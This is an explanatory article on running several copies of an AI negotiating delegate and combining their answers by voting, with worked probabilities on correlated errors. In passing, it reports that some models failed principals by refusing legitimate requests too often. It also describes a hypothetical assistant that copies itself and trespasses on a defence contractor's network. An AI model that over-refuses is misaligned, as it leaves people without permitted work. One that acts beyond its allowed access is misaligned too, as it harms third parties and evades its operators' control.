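# Running parallel copies of an AI delegate to vote, cross-check and negotiate

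## What it means to run several copies of one delegate

An AI delegate is a software agent that bargains, buys or sells on somebody else's behalf. Its core is a large language model, a program that generates text piece by piece. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* lists three other components: a harness of instructions and guardrails, tools such as email or a calendar, and the environment where the agent runs. The agent plans a step, takes it, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes the task or needs an answer from a human. A human broker works in much the same way, but whoever runs an AI delegate can start five or fifty copies of it and run them all at once.

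The principal is the person or firm the delegate acts for. The mandate is the principal's instructions and limits, such as a maximum price. The counterparty, human or AI, is the other side of the possible deal. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, describe the same three roles and stress that the counterparty cannot see the principal's private limits but may probe for them. In their example, a woman asks $15,000 for her used car, would accept $12,000, and tells her delegate not to reveal the lower figure. Products of this kind already exist. Li and Shi name Pine AI, which negotiates bills over the phone, and Google's "Ask for Me", which calls small businesses about prices. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), delegates traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees.

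A copy is one of several simultaneous runs of the same delegate, with the same model and mandate. Counting copies by runs is a convention that is enough for votes and negotiations, but lawyers may need a different one. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a home assistant that launches seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection and ends up trespassing on a defence contractor's network. They argue that the number of agents, one or eighteen, should depend on whether the copies pursue the same goals.

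Developers already offer parallel runs as a standard feature. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a beta function in which a root agent starts subagents that share its model and tools. Each subagent keeps its own context (the text on which the model bases its next output). By default, three can be active at once, and OpenAI sets no fixed upper limit. In one sample program, which resembles a purchasing decision, two subagents each look up one proposal (six weeks at medium risk, eight weeks at low risk) and the root agent compares them. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* compares several such arrangements for its programming agent, Claude Code. In one, a lead session assigns tasks to teammates that work in separate contexts and message each other. Both companies present these functions mainly as ways to divide a job into parts, but they can also be used to put the same question to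 every copy.

### A cleaning contract and three uses for copies

Suppose a small firm wants a cleaning contract for its offices. It tells its delegate that the contract must cost at most €50,000 a year in total and give the firm a right to leave within 90 days. One supplier offers €48,000 a year, with a renewal clause that is hard to understand. The price is €2,000 under the limit if the contract adds no other charges. The exit right is harder to check because it depends on what the renewal clause means. If the clause commits the firm to another full year, a wrong reading could cost it €48,000.

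The firm could have its copies vote on whether the offer meets the mandate. Each of, say, five copies receives the offer, the contract and the mandate, and answers yes or no without seeing the others' answers. A program then counts the votes. A case is one question put to the copies in this way.

In cross-checking, one copy examines the reasoning behind another copy's answer. The first copy writes down what the renewal clause obliges the firm to do. The second receives the contract and that reading, and searches for a sentence in the contract that contradicts it. The firm gets back a corrected reading or a list of points on which the contract is unclear, which may be more useful than a three-to-two vote.

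The firm could also have each copy negotiate with a different cleaning company. Each copy's negotiation with its counterparty is called a thread. A coordinator, which may be an ordinary program or another copy, directs the threads, and only the coordinator may commit the principal, in this case the firm. Without a coordinator, two copies could each accept an offer and leave the firm with two cleaning contracts.

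Voting and cross-checking are both meant to help the firm judge an existing offer more reliably, so their value depends on the copies making different mistakes. Parallel negotiation gets the firm more offers, and it would be useful even if every copy behaved identically, because different suppliers would still respond differently.

### Why copies of one model give different answers

A model asked the same question five times can give different answers, usually because its text is generated with deliberate randomness. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score z_i for every token i in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T). A decoding procedure then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The operator sets T, the temperature.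 A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works this through for a customer-service agent with four possible next actions, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The table gives each action's probability. The last column adds the chance that five copies, drawing separately, would all choose the most likely action.

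| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request | All five copies look up the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.10 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 0.02 |

The scores are the same in every row, so temperature alone moves the five copies from agreeing half the time to almost never agreeing.

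A different token often changes only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but it can change what an agent does. Hydari and Iqbal trace how the difference grows. Each chosen token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one. The finished text becomes an action, and the action's result enters the context for the next round. A copy that first searches the cleaning contract for "termination" will have different passages in its context from one that first searches for "renewal", and the two may reach different conclusions about the 90 days.

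The randomness is only pseudo-random, though, because a computer generates it from a starting number called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal show that two instances produce the same text, token for token, if they have the same weights, context, decoding settings, seed and numerical conditions. A firm that ran five copies under those conditions would get the same answer five times, so the unanimous vote would be no more informative than a single run.

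Numerical conditions are hard to match across copies. At temperature zero the decoder always takes the highest-scoring token, so every copy should write the same text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 different texts, which all matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

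The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which a computer adds the numbers. For example, a computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition, so an answer can depend slightly on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. The new routines were slower. In a separate test, a workload that normally took 26 seconds took 42 even with an improved version of them.

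Rounding differences can make copies of a delegate vary, but only to a limited extent. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these tiny differences change the chosen token when the two best scores are nearly equal. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured their effect on token probabilities and found it significant for probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8, and negligible near 0 or 1. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) cites earlier work in which longer outputs varied more from run to run, which would affect models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Rounding can therefore change a copy's answer where the model's probabilities were already close, but it will rarely change a reading of the renewal clause to which the model gives a probability near 1. Copies that produce different texts may also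 be giving the same answer, as in the Feynman test, since Queens is part of New York City.

Copies also differ because they receive different inputs. Fixing the seed doesn't keep a web page or a database entry from changing, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, so two copies that check a supplier's price list ten minutes apart may see different prices. In parallel negotiations, the inputs differ by design. After a dozen messages, copies talking to different cleaning companies have little context in common. Disagreement caused by different inputs may reflect a real change, such as a price increase, while disagreement from sampling reflects only the spread of the model's own probabilities. A firm whose copies disagree should probably first check whether they had the same information, so it needs to record each copy's context and tool results along with its final answer.

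### What the copies share

Every copy runs on the same weights, the numbers set during training, so all the copies have the same learned knowledge and habits. They also work from the same mandate. If the firm forgot to specify whether "total cost" includes tax, the omission affects all five copies. They usually have the same documents too, and a page missing from the scanned contract is missing for every copy.

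Sampling does not remove any of this, because the probabilities it draws answers from come from the shared weights and the shared text. If the model has a 90 per cent chance of misreading the renewal clause, about nine copies in ten will misread it, whether the firm runs five or five hundred. This is a shared error, a case on which most copies would give the same wrong answer however many there were.

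Li and Shi's tests give some idea of how much a delegate's behaviour depends on its underlying model. They ran 13 models through conversations in which an agent had to protect its principal's interests without refusing the principal's own legitimate requests, and repeated the tests with five different seeds. Nine models failed their principal in at most 19.5 per cent of the trials. Three failed in at least 53.6 per cent, almost always by refusing too much. The split appeared even without special instructions about loyalty, and it followed individual releases more than manufacturers. For example, Qwen3-32B was in the better group and Qwen3.5-27B in the worse one. A firm whose delegate ran on one of the three worse models would mostly get more refusals by adding copies. However, these are average rates, and two runs can fail equally often on different requests. The usefulness of a vote depends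 on the error correlation, or how strongly one copy's error predicts another's across cases, which cannot be calculated from an average failure rate.

### Compared with hiring several people

Hiring a second person for a second opinion costs more than running another copy of a delegate, and the person also has to learn what the principal wants. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) notes that even a freelancer needs time for this, whereas one successful AI agent can work many jobs at once. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) goes further and suggests that the obstacles that keep human firms from growing without bound are intrinsic to humans and may not apply to AI. That is a conjecture about whole economies, but a small business can also benefit from copying. The cleaning firm, for example, writes its mandate once and every copy starts from it. However, OpenAI warns that subagents can increase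 token use, and five copies that each read the whole contract will process roughly five times as much text as one.

People may also put in less effort when others share the task. If three advisers know that all three are checking the renewal clause, each has to do all the work of a careful reading, while somebody else will probably catch a mistake, or at least everybody will share the blame. A copy whose context doesn't mention other copies has no such reason to put in less effort, because its input is the same whether it runs alone or alongside nineteen others. An operator who tells the copies about each other can no longer rely on this.

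Copies' answers are also easier to compare than those of human advisers. Three human advisers may have had different briefings and read different drafts, and one of them may earn a commission if the deal goes through. When they disagree, the principal has to work out which of these differences, if any, explain it. With copies, the operator can hold the model, mandate and documents fixed and vary only the sampling.

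Copies cost little to run and their answers are easy to compare, but they make similar mistakes. Human advisers have different experience. A former office manager may remember a cleaning contract that renewed itself before anyone noticed, while a lawyer will look for the definition of "term" on another page. Their mistakes can overlap too, since people in one profession learn many of the same things, but the firm can choose advisers from different backgrounds. Starting another copy doesn't add a different background. If training left the model with a mistaken idea of how such renewal clauses work, a sixth copy will start with the same idea as the first five.

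## How several answers become one decision

Suppose the cleaning firm's five copies have each read the supplier's contract and written a page of reasoning about it. The firm now has to turn five pages into one decision. The standard method is self-consistency, in which an operator samples several answers from one model and takes the most frequent. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for arithmetic and common-sense questions.

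### Sample, reduce, count

The operator gives every copy the same prompt, asks for reasoning before the answer, and samples at a temperature above zero. Wang and colleagues used temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7.

A program then extracts the final answer from each text so that it can compare them. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) writes this step as a_k = Extract(y_k), where y_k is the full text from copy k and a_k is its final answer. Wang and colleagues' program looked for the words "The answer is" and kept what followed. In a mandate check, each copy could end with a line that contains only "yes" or "no". If the wording is looser, a copy may write "yes, provided the supplier confirms that clause 14 does not apply", and a program that searches for "yes" would record an approval that the copy never gave, so it is safer to count a conditional yes as a no.

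Last, the program counts. With N copies, it picks

â = arg max_a Σ_{k=1}^{N} 1(a_k = a),

where 1(a_k = a) equals 1 if copy k gave answer a, and 0 otherwise. The reasoning plays no part in the count, so two copies that approve the contract for incompatible reasons still add up to two approvals. An odd number of copies avoids ties on a yes-or-no question. With an even number, the firm can treat a tie as a refusal.

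In 2022, voting over 40 samples per question raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but raised the much weaker UL2-20B only from 4.1 to 7.3. Newer models can gain less because they make fewer errors for a vote to correct. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2026), voting over 10 samples per question raised Llama 3.1 8B's average across six sets of short-answer questions from 64.3 to 72.2 per cent, but the larger Llama 3.3 70B's only from 81.4 to 82.7. All these questions have one known, short answer, and none involves work such as reading a contract for a client. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) cites a comparison in which plain voting beat six more elaborate, automated multi-agent frameworks almost everywhere, often at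 less than a tenth of the cost.

Voting helps because copies that reason correctly tend to reach the same answer, while those that make mistakes tend to reach different ones. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, the right answer can therefore win even if each copy finds it only 30 per cent of the time. This doesn't apply to yes-or-no questions, where every mistaken copy gives the same wrong answer.

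Suppose another supplier quotes hourly rates with a list of surcharges, and the true yearly total is €51,200, which is over the firm's €50,000 limit. Only 30 per cent of copies get this total right. The other 70 per cent make various mistakes and are split evenly among five wrong totals, all under €50,000, so each wrong total gets 14 per cent of the answers. If enough copies report their totals, €51,200 will be the most common and the program will reject the offer. If they report only whether the total is within the limit, 70 per cent will say yes, and adding copies will make a wrong majority more likely. It is therefore better to ask the copies for their totals and have the program compare the most common one with €50,000. This works only if the mistakes differ. If the wrong copies all overlooked the same surcharge, the program would accept the offer under either method.

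### Free text, weights and prices

Counting identical answers doesn't work when a question needs a long answer. If the firm asks what the renewal clause obliges it to do, five copies will write five different paragraphs. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, put all the candidate texts into a new prompt and had the model choose the one most consistent with the rest. With eight candidates, this came close to ordinary voting where both were possible, scoring 90.2 per cent against 90.4 on GSM8K with the model PaLM 2-L. Shuffling the candidates made little difference. With 16 candidates, accuracy on GSM8K fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt and the model's imperfect counting may explain the drop.

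Oh and Lee found a wider gap. On short questions, universal self-consistency with Llama 3.1 8B averaged 67.7 per cent, against 72.2 for a plain count. On competition mathematics, the model chose a text from the largest group of matching answers only 72 per cent of the time. The kind of text may matter too. In two examples in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025), a model compared solutions to a school mathematics problem step by step, but gave its verdict on computer programs without such a comparison. Universal self-consistency seems reasonable for picking which explanation of the renewal clause the firm should read, but poor for counting approvals.

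Oh and Lee's own method adds six specially trained tokens to the end of each answer, turns the model's internal state at those tokens into a vector, and picks an answer whose vector lies close to many of the others. It came within half a point of plain voting on short answers and did slightly better than universal self-consistency on long ones, while adding less than 1 per cent to the running time. But the operator has to train the tokens and needs access to the model's internals, which a firm that rents a model over the internet usually lacks.

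An operator can also give some votes more weight than others. Wang and colleagues found that weighting each answer by the probability the model gave to its text did not improve accuracy. On GSM8K the plain count scored 74.4 per cent and the weighted count 74.1, because the model rated its solutions, right or wrong, as about equally likely. Weights from a separate checker may be more useful. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) selects the answer with the highest total score, a* = arg max_a Σ s_i · 1(a_i = a), where s_i is the score that a verifier, a program that judges solutions, gives to solution i. If three copies approve the contract with scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and two reject it with 0.9 and 0.8, rejection wins by 1.7 to 1.0. The firm would first need a verifier that can score contract readings reliably, and a bad one could overturn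 a correct majority.

Prices need a different rule, because five estimates may all differ by a few euros. Suppose five copies put the contract's yearly cost at €46,800, €47,500, €48,000, €48,900 and, after a misplaced zero, €480,000. The error pulls the mean up to €134,240, but the median (the middle figure) is €48,000. With an odd number of copies, the median also agrees with a majority vote on whether the cost is within a given limit. The median works badly when the copies have split between two readings. If two copies leave out a 20 per cent tax and report €48,000, and two include it and report €57,600, the median is €52,800, which is wrong on either reading.

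### Stopping once one answer is ahead

Five votes are more than the firm needs if the first three agree, and perhaps too few if they split. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a program keep sampling until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose there are two possible answers, each vote is right with probability p, and the votes are independent. The right answer then wins with probability

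P = 1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k).

We can see this by pairing each sequence of votes with the one in which every vote is flipped. A sequence that ends with the right answer k votes ahead has some number m of wrong votes and m + k right ones, so its probability is p^(m+k) · (1−p)^m. The flipped sequence ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead, and its probability is p^m · (1−p)^(m+k). The first sequence is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever m is, so the same ratio holds between the two outcomes overall. For p = 0.9 and k = 3, the ratio is 729 to 1.

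The program needs k(2P−1)/(2p−1) votes on average. The table gives the results for copies that are right 90 per cent and 60 per cent of the time.

| Lead needed (k) | Wrong answer wins, p = 0.9 | Average votes, p = 0.9 | Wrong answer wins, p = 0.6 | Average votes, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.0 | 40% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 31% | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 3.7 | 23% | 8.1 |
| 4 | 0.015% | 5.0 | 16% | 13.4 |

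At 90 per cent accuracy, a majority vote of five copies is wrong 0.86 per cent of the time. Adding copies until one answer leads by three votes is wrong about a sixth as often and takes fewer votes on average, because extra votes are needed only when copies disagree. The operator can run the first three copies at the same time and add more only if they disagree, so most cases finish in one round.

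Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3 and a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, to solve a 20-disc Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. Their program also threw out answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such answers were more often wrong and tended to go wrong on the same moves. The task suited voting because the prompt contained the strategy, each copy had to make only one move, and only about one in a thousand answers of normal length was wrong. Even so, one move took 18 rounds.

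A renewal clause has no such strategy, and p could be below one half. If it is, requiring a larger lead makes the right answer less likely to win. At p = 0.3, the right answer wins a vote that requires a lead of three only 7 per cent of the time. The program also needs a maximum number of votes, since two close answers can keep trading the lead. The firm has to decide beforehand whether to refuse the offer or ask a person if the vote reaches that maximum.

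### How many approvals a signature should need

When copies vote on whether to sign, the firm can mistakenly sign a bad offer, meaning one that breaks the mandate, or refuse a good one. Suppose that each of five copies judges either kind of offer correctly 90 per cent of the time and, for now, that their errors are independent.

| Minimum approvals out of five | A bad offer passes | The firm refuses a good offer |
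|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

With five copies, a simple majority treats signing a bad deal and rejecting a good one as equally serious mistakes. Requiring four approvals makes signing a bad deal almost 20 times rarer, but it also lets two mistaken copies block a good one. If the firm requires all five, a single mistaken copy can block a good deal.

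The right threshold depends on how much each mistake costs the firm. Each copy approves a good offer with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1, so each approval multiplies the odds that the offer is good by nine, and each rejection divides them by nine. If good and bad offers are equally common, the odds that the offer is good are 9 to 1 after a 3–2 vote in favour, 729 to 1 after 4–1, and 59,049 to 1 after 5–0. The firm should sign when these odds exceed the cost of signing a bad offer divided by the cost of missing a good one.

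In the cleaning example, a misread renewal clause could cost the firm another year's fee of €48,000. If the firm turns down a good offer and has to take the next one at €50,000, it loses €2,000. The ratio is 24, so the firm needs at least four approvals. Requiring all five makes sense only above a ratio of 729. An office-cleaning contract is unlikely to reach that, but a guarantee that could bankrupt the firm might. The odds also depend on how many offers break the mandate. If nine in ten do, all the odds fall by a factor of nine, and a 3–2 vote leaves an even chance that the offer is good.

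The lead rule can also guard against one mistake more than the other. For example, the firm could sign once approvals are three ahead and refuse once rejections are two ahead. At 90 per cent accuracy, it would then sign a bad offer 0.14 per cent of the time and refuse a good one 1.2 per cent of the time, using fewer than four votes on average. With the cleaning firm's costs, and with good and bad offers equally common, the expected loss is about half that of requiring four approvals out of five.

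These figures are probably too good, because copies of one model don't make independent errors. Patel, Surendira and colleagues at the software company Lyzr also assume independence in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), where they calculate that five agents with a 5 per cent error rate have a joint error of 0.11 per cent. Their agents run on different models, which makes independence easier to defend than for copies. In Anchan and Sen's model, some failures are common to all samples, so adding samples cannot reduce the error below a certain floor. If that floor is high, a 4–1 vote would give odds far below 729 to 1.

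### Voting on the deal or on each condition

The firm's mandate has two conditions, the cost limit and the exit right. Suppose three copies judge an offer as follows.

| | Cost within the limit? | Exit right present? | Offer meets the mandate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | yes | yes | yes |
| Copy B | yes | no | no |
| Copy C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each copy's answers are consistent with one another, but the majority's answers are not. The firm signs this contract if the copies vote on each condition separately and both pass, but refuses it by two to one if they vote once on the whole deal.

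Legal scholars know this as the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, illustrate it with three judges who must decide whether a valid contract existed and whether the defendant broke it. If a deal must meet three conditions and each of three copies objects to a different one, all three copies reject the deal, even though each condition passes by two votes to one. List and Pettit prove that no systematic procedure that meets a few modest requirements can always avoid such contradictions. A group that wants a consistent result may have to overrule a majority on some question, and the firm has to decide in advance which one.

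How often this happens depends on the voters. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2001) puts the probability at 9.4 per cent for three independent voters when all four combinations of yes and no are equally likely. If three copies are each right 90 per cent of the time on each condition, and the offer meets both, the probability is 3.9 per cent. One copy must be right on both conditions (0.81), another wrong only about the cost (0.09) and the third wrong only about the exit right (0.09), and there are six ways to assign these roles. The paper also shows that when both conditions hold, and voters are better than chance on each but right less than about 71 per cent of the time (the square root of one half), the contradiction becomes almost certain as the number of voters grows. This is because most voters are then right about each condition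 separately, but fewer than half are right about both.

Voting on each condition separately makes better use of what each copy got right. If the offer in the table is good, copy B misread the exit clause and copy C misread the cost, but the majority was right on both points. List shows that when both conditions hold, this procedure is never worse than a vote on the whole deal. With five copies at 90 per cent accuracy per condition, the firm would refuse a good offer 1.7 per cent of the time, against 5.1 per cent with a whole-deal vote. When it refused an offer, it would also know which condition failed and could ask the supplier to change that clause.

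A vote on the whole deal is stricter than separate votes on each condition. A majority that approves the whole offer also approves each condition, so any offer that passes the whole-deal vote would pass the separate votes too, but the reverse isn't true. When at least one condition fails, the whole-deal vote is therefore never more likely to approve the offer wrongly. If the exit right is missing, five copies would wrongly approve the contract 0.63 per cent of the time in a whole-deal vote and 0.85 per cent in separate votes. In a whole-deal vote, a copy can also reject the offer over something the firm forgot to list, such as a clause that lets the supplier raise its price every month.

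The reverse happens when a mandate offers alternatives. Suppose the firm will accept either a 90-day exit right or a price below €40,000. One copy finds only the exit right, another finds only the low price, and the third finds neither. Each alternative fails by two votes to one, but two of the three copies approve the deal.

For the cleaning contract, a higher threshold removes most of the difficulty. If the firm requires four approvals out of five on each of its two conditions, then in any contract that passes, at most one copy objects to the cost and at most one to the exit right. At least three copies therefore approve the whole deal, so the firm can no longer sign against the majority. A contract without the exit right passes 0.04 per cent of the time. The firm refuses 16 per cent of good offers, which is a lot, but at its cost ratio of 24 the rule still has a lower expected loss than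 a simple majority, whether counted on each condition or on the whole deal, if good offers and offers without the exit right are equally common. The guarantee fails with three conditions, because three copies could each object to a different one, leaving only two that approve everything. The copies can answer all the questions in one run, so the program can count both ways and withhold the signature when the results conflict.

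### Who holds the signature

These thresholds protect the firm only if the copies cannot sign the contract themselves. If every copy can sign, the first to approve an offer can commit the firm before the others have voted. If each of five copies independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a bad offer, the firm then has a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of ending up with a bad contract, compared with 0.86 per cent under a majority vote.

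In Meyerson and colleagues' program, the copies only propose moves. A separate routine discards malformed proposals, counts the rest and returns the one move that enters the solution. Patel and colleagues similarly distinguish reasoning tasks, such as comparison and extraction, from actions that involve outside systems. They require safeguards that make those actions idempotent, which means that repeating one has no further effect. In the cleaning firm's case, the copies could read the contract and look up prices, but only the coordinator would have the credentials to accept an offer.

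The coordinator should be an ordinary program here, since programs count easily and, as Chen and colleagues found, more reliably than language models. Besides counting approvals, the program must confirm that all the votes refer to the same version of the contract, because the supplier may send a revised draft during the vote. It must also confirm that the offer is still open and that it has not already accepted the offer. The threshold should be a fixed number of approvals, so that a rule of four out of five doesn't become two out of two when three copies crash.

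The firm also has to set the voting rule before it sees any votes. If it repeats the five-copy vote whenever the result is against signing, the chance that a bad offer wins at least one majority rises from 0.86 per cent in one round to 8.2 per cent over ten. An employee keen to close the deal could do this without meaning any harm, so the coordinator should refuse a second vote unless the offer or the mandate has changed.

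A copy that cannot sign the supplier's contract itself adds only one approval to the count if a passage in the contract misleads it. But all five copies read the same passage, and if it misleads most of them, the coordinator will sign even though it counts their votes correctly.

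## How much reliability correlated copies add

A majority of five copies will be wrong 0.86 per cent of the time if each copy is right 90 per cent of the time and the copies err independently. The cleaning firm can check the 90 per cent by running one copy on old contracts whose meaning the firm already knows. Independence is harder to check, and how far the true error rate is from 0.86 per cent depends on how the copies' errors are spread across the firm's cases.

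### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's theorem of 1785, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls the first and simplest jury theorem. It concerns a group choosing between two options, such as guilty or innocent, by majority vote. Suppose each voter independently has the same probability q, above one half, of picking the right option. Then larger groups are more likely to be right (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. With q = 0.6, one voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right 68 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 is right about 98 per cent of the time.

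Adding two voters to an odd-sized group changes the result only if the group was split by a single vote and both new voters side with the minority. Suppose there are 2m + 1 original voters and every voter is independently right with probability q. The new voters turn a narrow wrong result into a right one with probability C·q^m(1−q)^(m+1)·q², and a narrow right result into a wrong one with probability C·q^(m+1)(1−q)^m·(1−q)², where C is the number of ways the original votes can produce either split. The first probability is q/(1−q) times the second, so the two extra voters make the group more reliable if q is above one half and less reliable if it is below.

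Votes are independent here if, once we know which option is right, learning one voter's vote doesn't help us predict another's. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call this premise "notoriously violated" and blame it for the misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. Dietrich and List explain the violation by noting that jurors all see the same body of evidence, not the truth itself. If that evidence favors the wrong option, jurors tend to go wrong together. Dietrich and List therefore model jurors as independent given the evidence, but not given the truth.

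The same is true of the firm's copies, which share the model as well as the evidence.

### Cases with different error rates

On a single case, however, copies fit the assumption of independence better than jurors do. Copies given the same contract, mandate and question differ only in their randomly drawn tokens. The computer draws these separately for each copy, so the copies err independently on that case, all with the same probability p. But p varies between cases, and may be 2 per cent for a plainly worded contract and 90 per cent for one whose renewal clause the model has learned to misread. This no longer holds if the copies can see each other's answers, or if a supplier's price list changes between runs.

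In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) apply this model to groups of language-model agents. They credit the model's formula for the error correlation to Philip Boland (1989) and Krishna Ladha (1992), who studied correlated votes. The derivation of the formula starts with a case picked at random. X₁ is 1 if the first copy errs on that case and 0 otherwise, X₂ is defined the same way for the second copy, and p̄ is the average of p over all cases.

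Each copy errs with probability p̄ overall, so X₁ and X₂ each have variance p̄(1−p̄). On a case with error rate p, both copies err with probability p × p. Over all cases, then, they both err with probability E[p²], the average of p². The covariance of X₁ and X₂ is E[p²] − p̄², which is the definition of Var(p), the variance of the error rate between cases. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

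ρ = Var(p) / (p̄(1−p̄)).

The correlation ρ between the copies' errors is zero only if all cases are equally difficult, and 1 only if the copies are either all correct or all wrong on every case. It can be high even if the copies don't influence each other. If one copy errs, the case is probably difficult, so a second copy is more likely to err too. The second copy's chance of erring rises from p̄, the average error rate, to p̄ + ρ(1−p̄).

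The same model shows where voting stops helping. As the firm adds copies, the share of wrong votes on a case settles at that case's p. On a yes-or-no question, the majority therefore ends up right if p is below one half and wrong if it is above. Voting cannot correct cases whose most likely answer is wrong. These are shared errors, and their share of all cases is the lowest error rate voting can reach.

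### A hundred offers

Suppose the firm's delegate checks 100 offers against the mandate, with a yes or no for each. Each copy errs 2 per cent of the time in 85 ordinary cases, 30 per cent in 10 hard cases and 90 per cent in 5 misleading cases. One copy then makes 1.7 + 3.0 + 4.5 = 9.2 errors on average. The table gives the average number of wrong decisions per 100 offers under a majority vote. The last column gives the number calculated from Condorcet's theorem for independent copies that each err 9.2 per cent of the time.

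| Copies | Ordinary cases | Hard cases | Misleading cases | Total | Total if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 3.00 | 4.50 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 2.16 | 4.86 | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.63 | 4.96 | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| 11 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 5.00 | 5.8 | 0.02 |
| 31 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 5.00 | 5.1 | under 0.001 |

Five copies remove nearly all the errors on ordinary cases and almost half of those on hard ones. On misleading cases they do slightly worse than one copy, because a single copy is right one time in ten and the vote is almost never right. These cases account for three quarters of the errors left after a vote of five. Adding more copies won't fix them, so the total error rate can never fall below 5 per cent. If the copies' errors were independent, five copies would reduce it to 0.7 per cent.

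The extra copies may still be worth running. If a wrong decision costs the firm €2,000 on average, going from one copy to five saves about €52 per offer, and going from five to eleven saves another €16. Having a model read one contract a few more times probably costs less than that. The firm would make a mistake only if it believed the 0.7 per cent figure and stopped checking contracts in other ways.

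Improving the input can reduce errors more than adding copies. Suppose the five misleading contracts all use the same kind of renewal clause, and a sentence in the delegate's instructions explaining such clauses lowers the error rate on them from 90 to 30 per cent. The error rate across all offers then falls from 9.2 to 6.2 per cent for a single copy, and from 6.6 to 2.5 per cent for a vote of five. The vote improves more because each copy now errs on those contracts less than half the time, so the majority is usually right.

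How quickly extra copies help also depends on how far p is from one half. On a case with an error rate of 30 per cent, 31 copies bring the vote's error rate below 1 per cent. At 45 per cent, the firm would need more than 500 copies.

Voting can make a delegate less reliable even when each copy is right more often than not on average. Suppose p is 30 per cent on half of the cases and 55 per cent on the other half. One copy errs 42.5 per cent of the time. Eleven copies reduce this to 36 per cent, because the vote quickly corrects the first half of the cases and only slowly makes the second half worse. With 101 copies the error is back up to 42 per cent, and it approaches 50 per cent as more are added. In 2024, Lingjiao Chen and colleagues used such mixtures of easy and hard questions to explain why more model calls can first raise accuracy and then lower it. Fortuna and Bertalanič base their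 account of the limit on that work. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that, under premises they consider defensible, large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". Those premises must exclude mixtures like this one, and a firm cannot assume without testing that its own cases satisfy them.

### The effective number of copies

In the example with 100 offers, the average of p² is 0.0498, so Var(p) = 0.0498 − 0.092² = 0.0414. Dividing by 0.092 × 0.908 gives a ρ of about 0.50. When one copy errs on an offer, a second copy also errs on it 54 per cent of the time, compared with 9.2 per cent for an offer picked at random.

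The effective number of copies converts ρ into a head count. Let σ² be the variance of a single copy's error, and consider the share of N copies that err on a random case. The variance of this share is the sum of N variances and N(N−1) covariances, divided by N²:

(Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²) / N² = σ² · (1+(N−1)ρ) / N.

For N independent copies the variance would be σ²/N, so the correlated copies reduce the variance by as much as N/(1+(N−1)ρ) independent ones would. Fortuna and Bertalanič take this formula for the effective number of copies from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling, where a similar problem arises when people in the same group give similar answers. The effective number approaches 1/ρ as N grows. With a ρ of 0.50, three copies count as 1.5 independent ones, five as 1.7 and thirty as 1.95, and adding more never raises the effective number above about 2.

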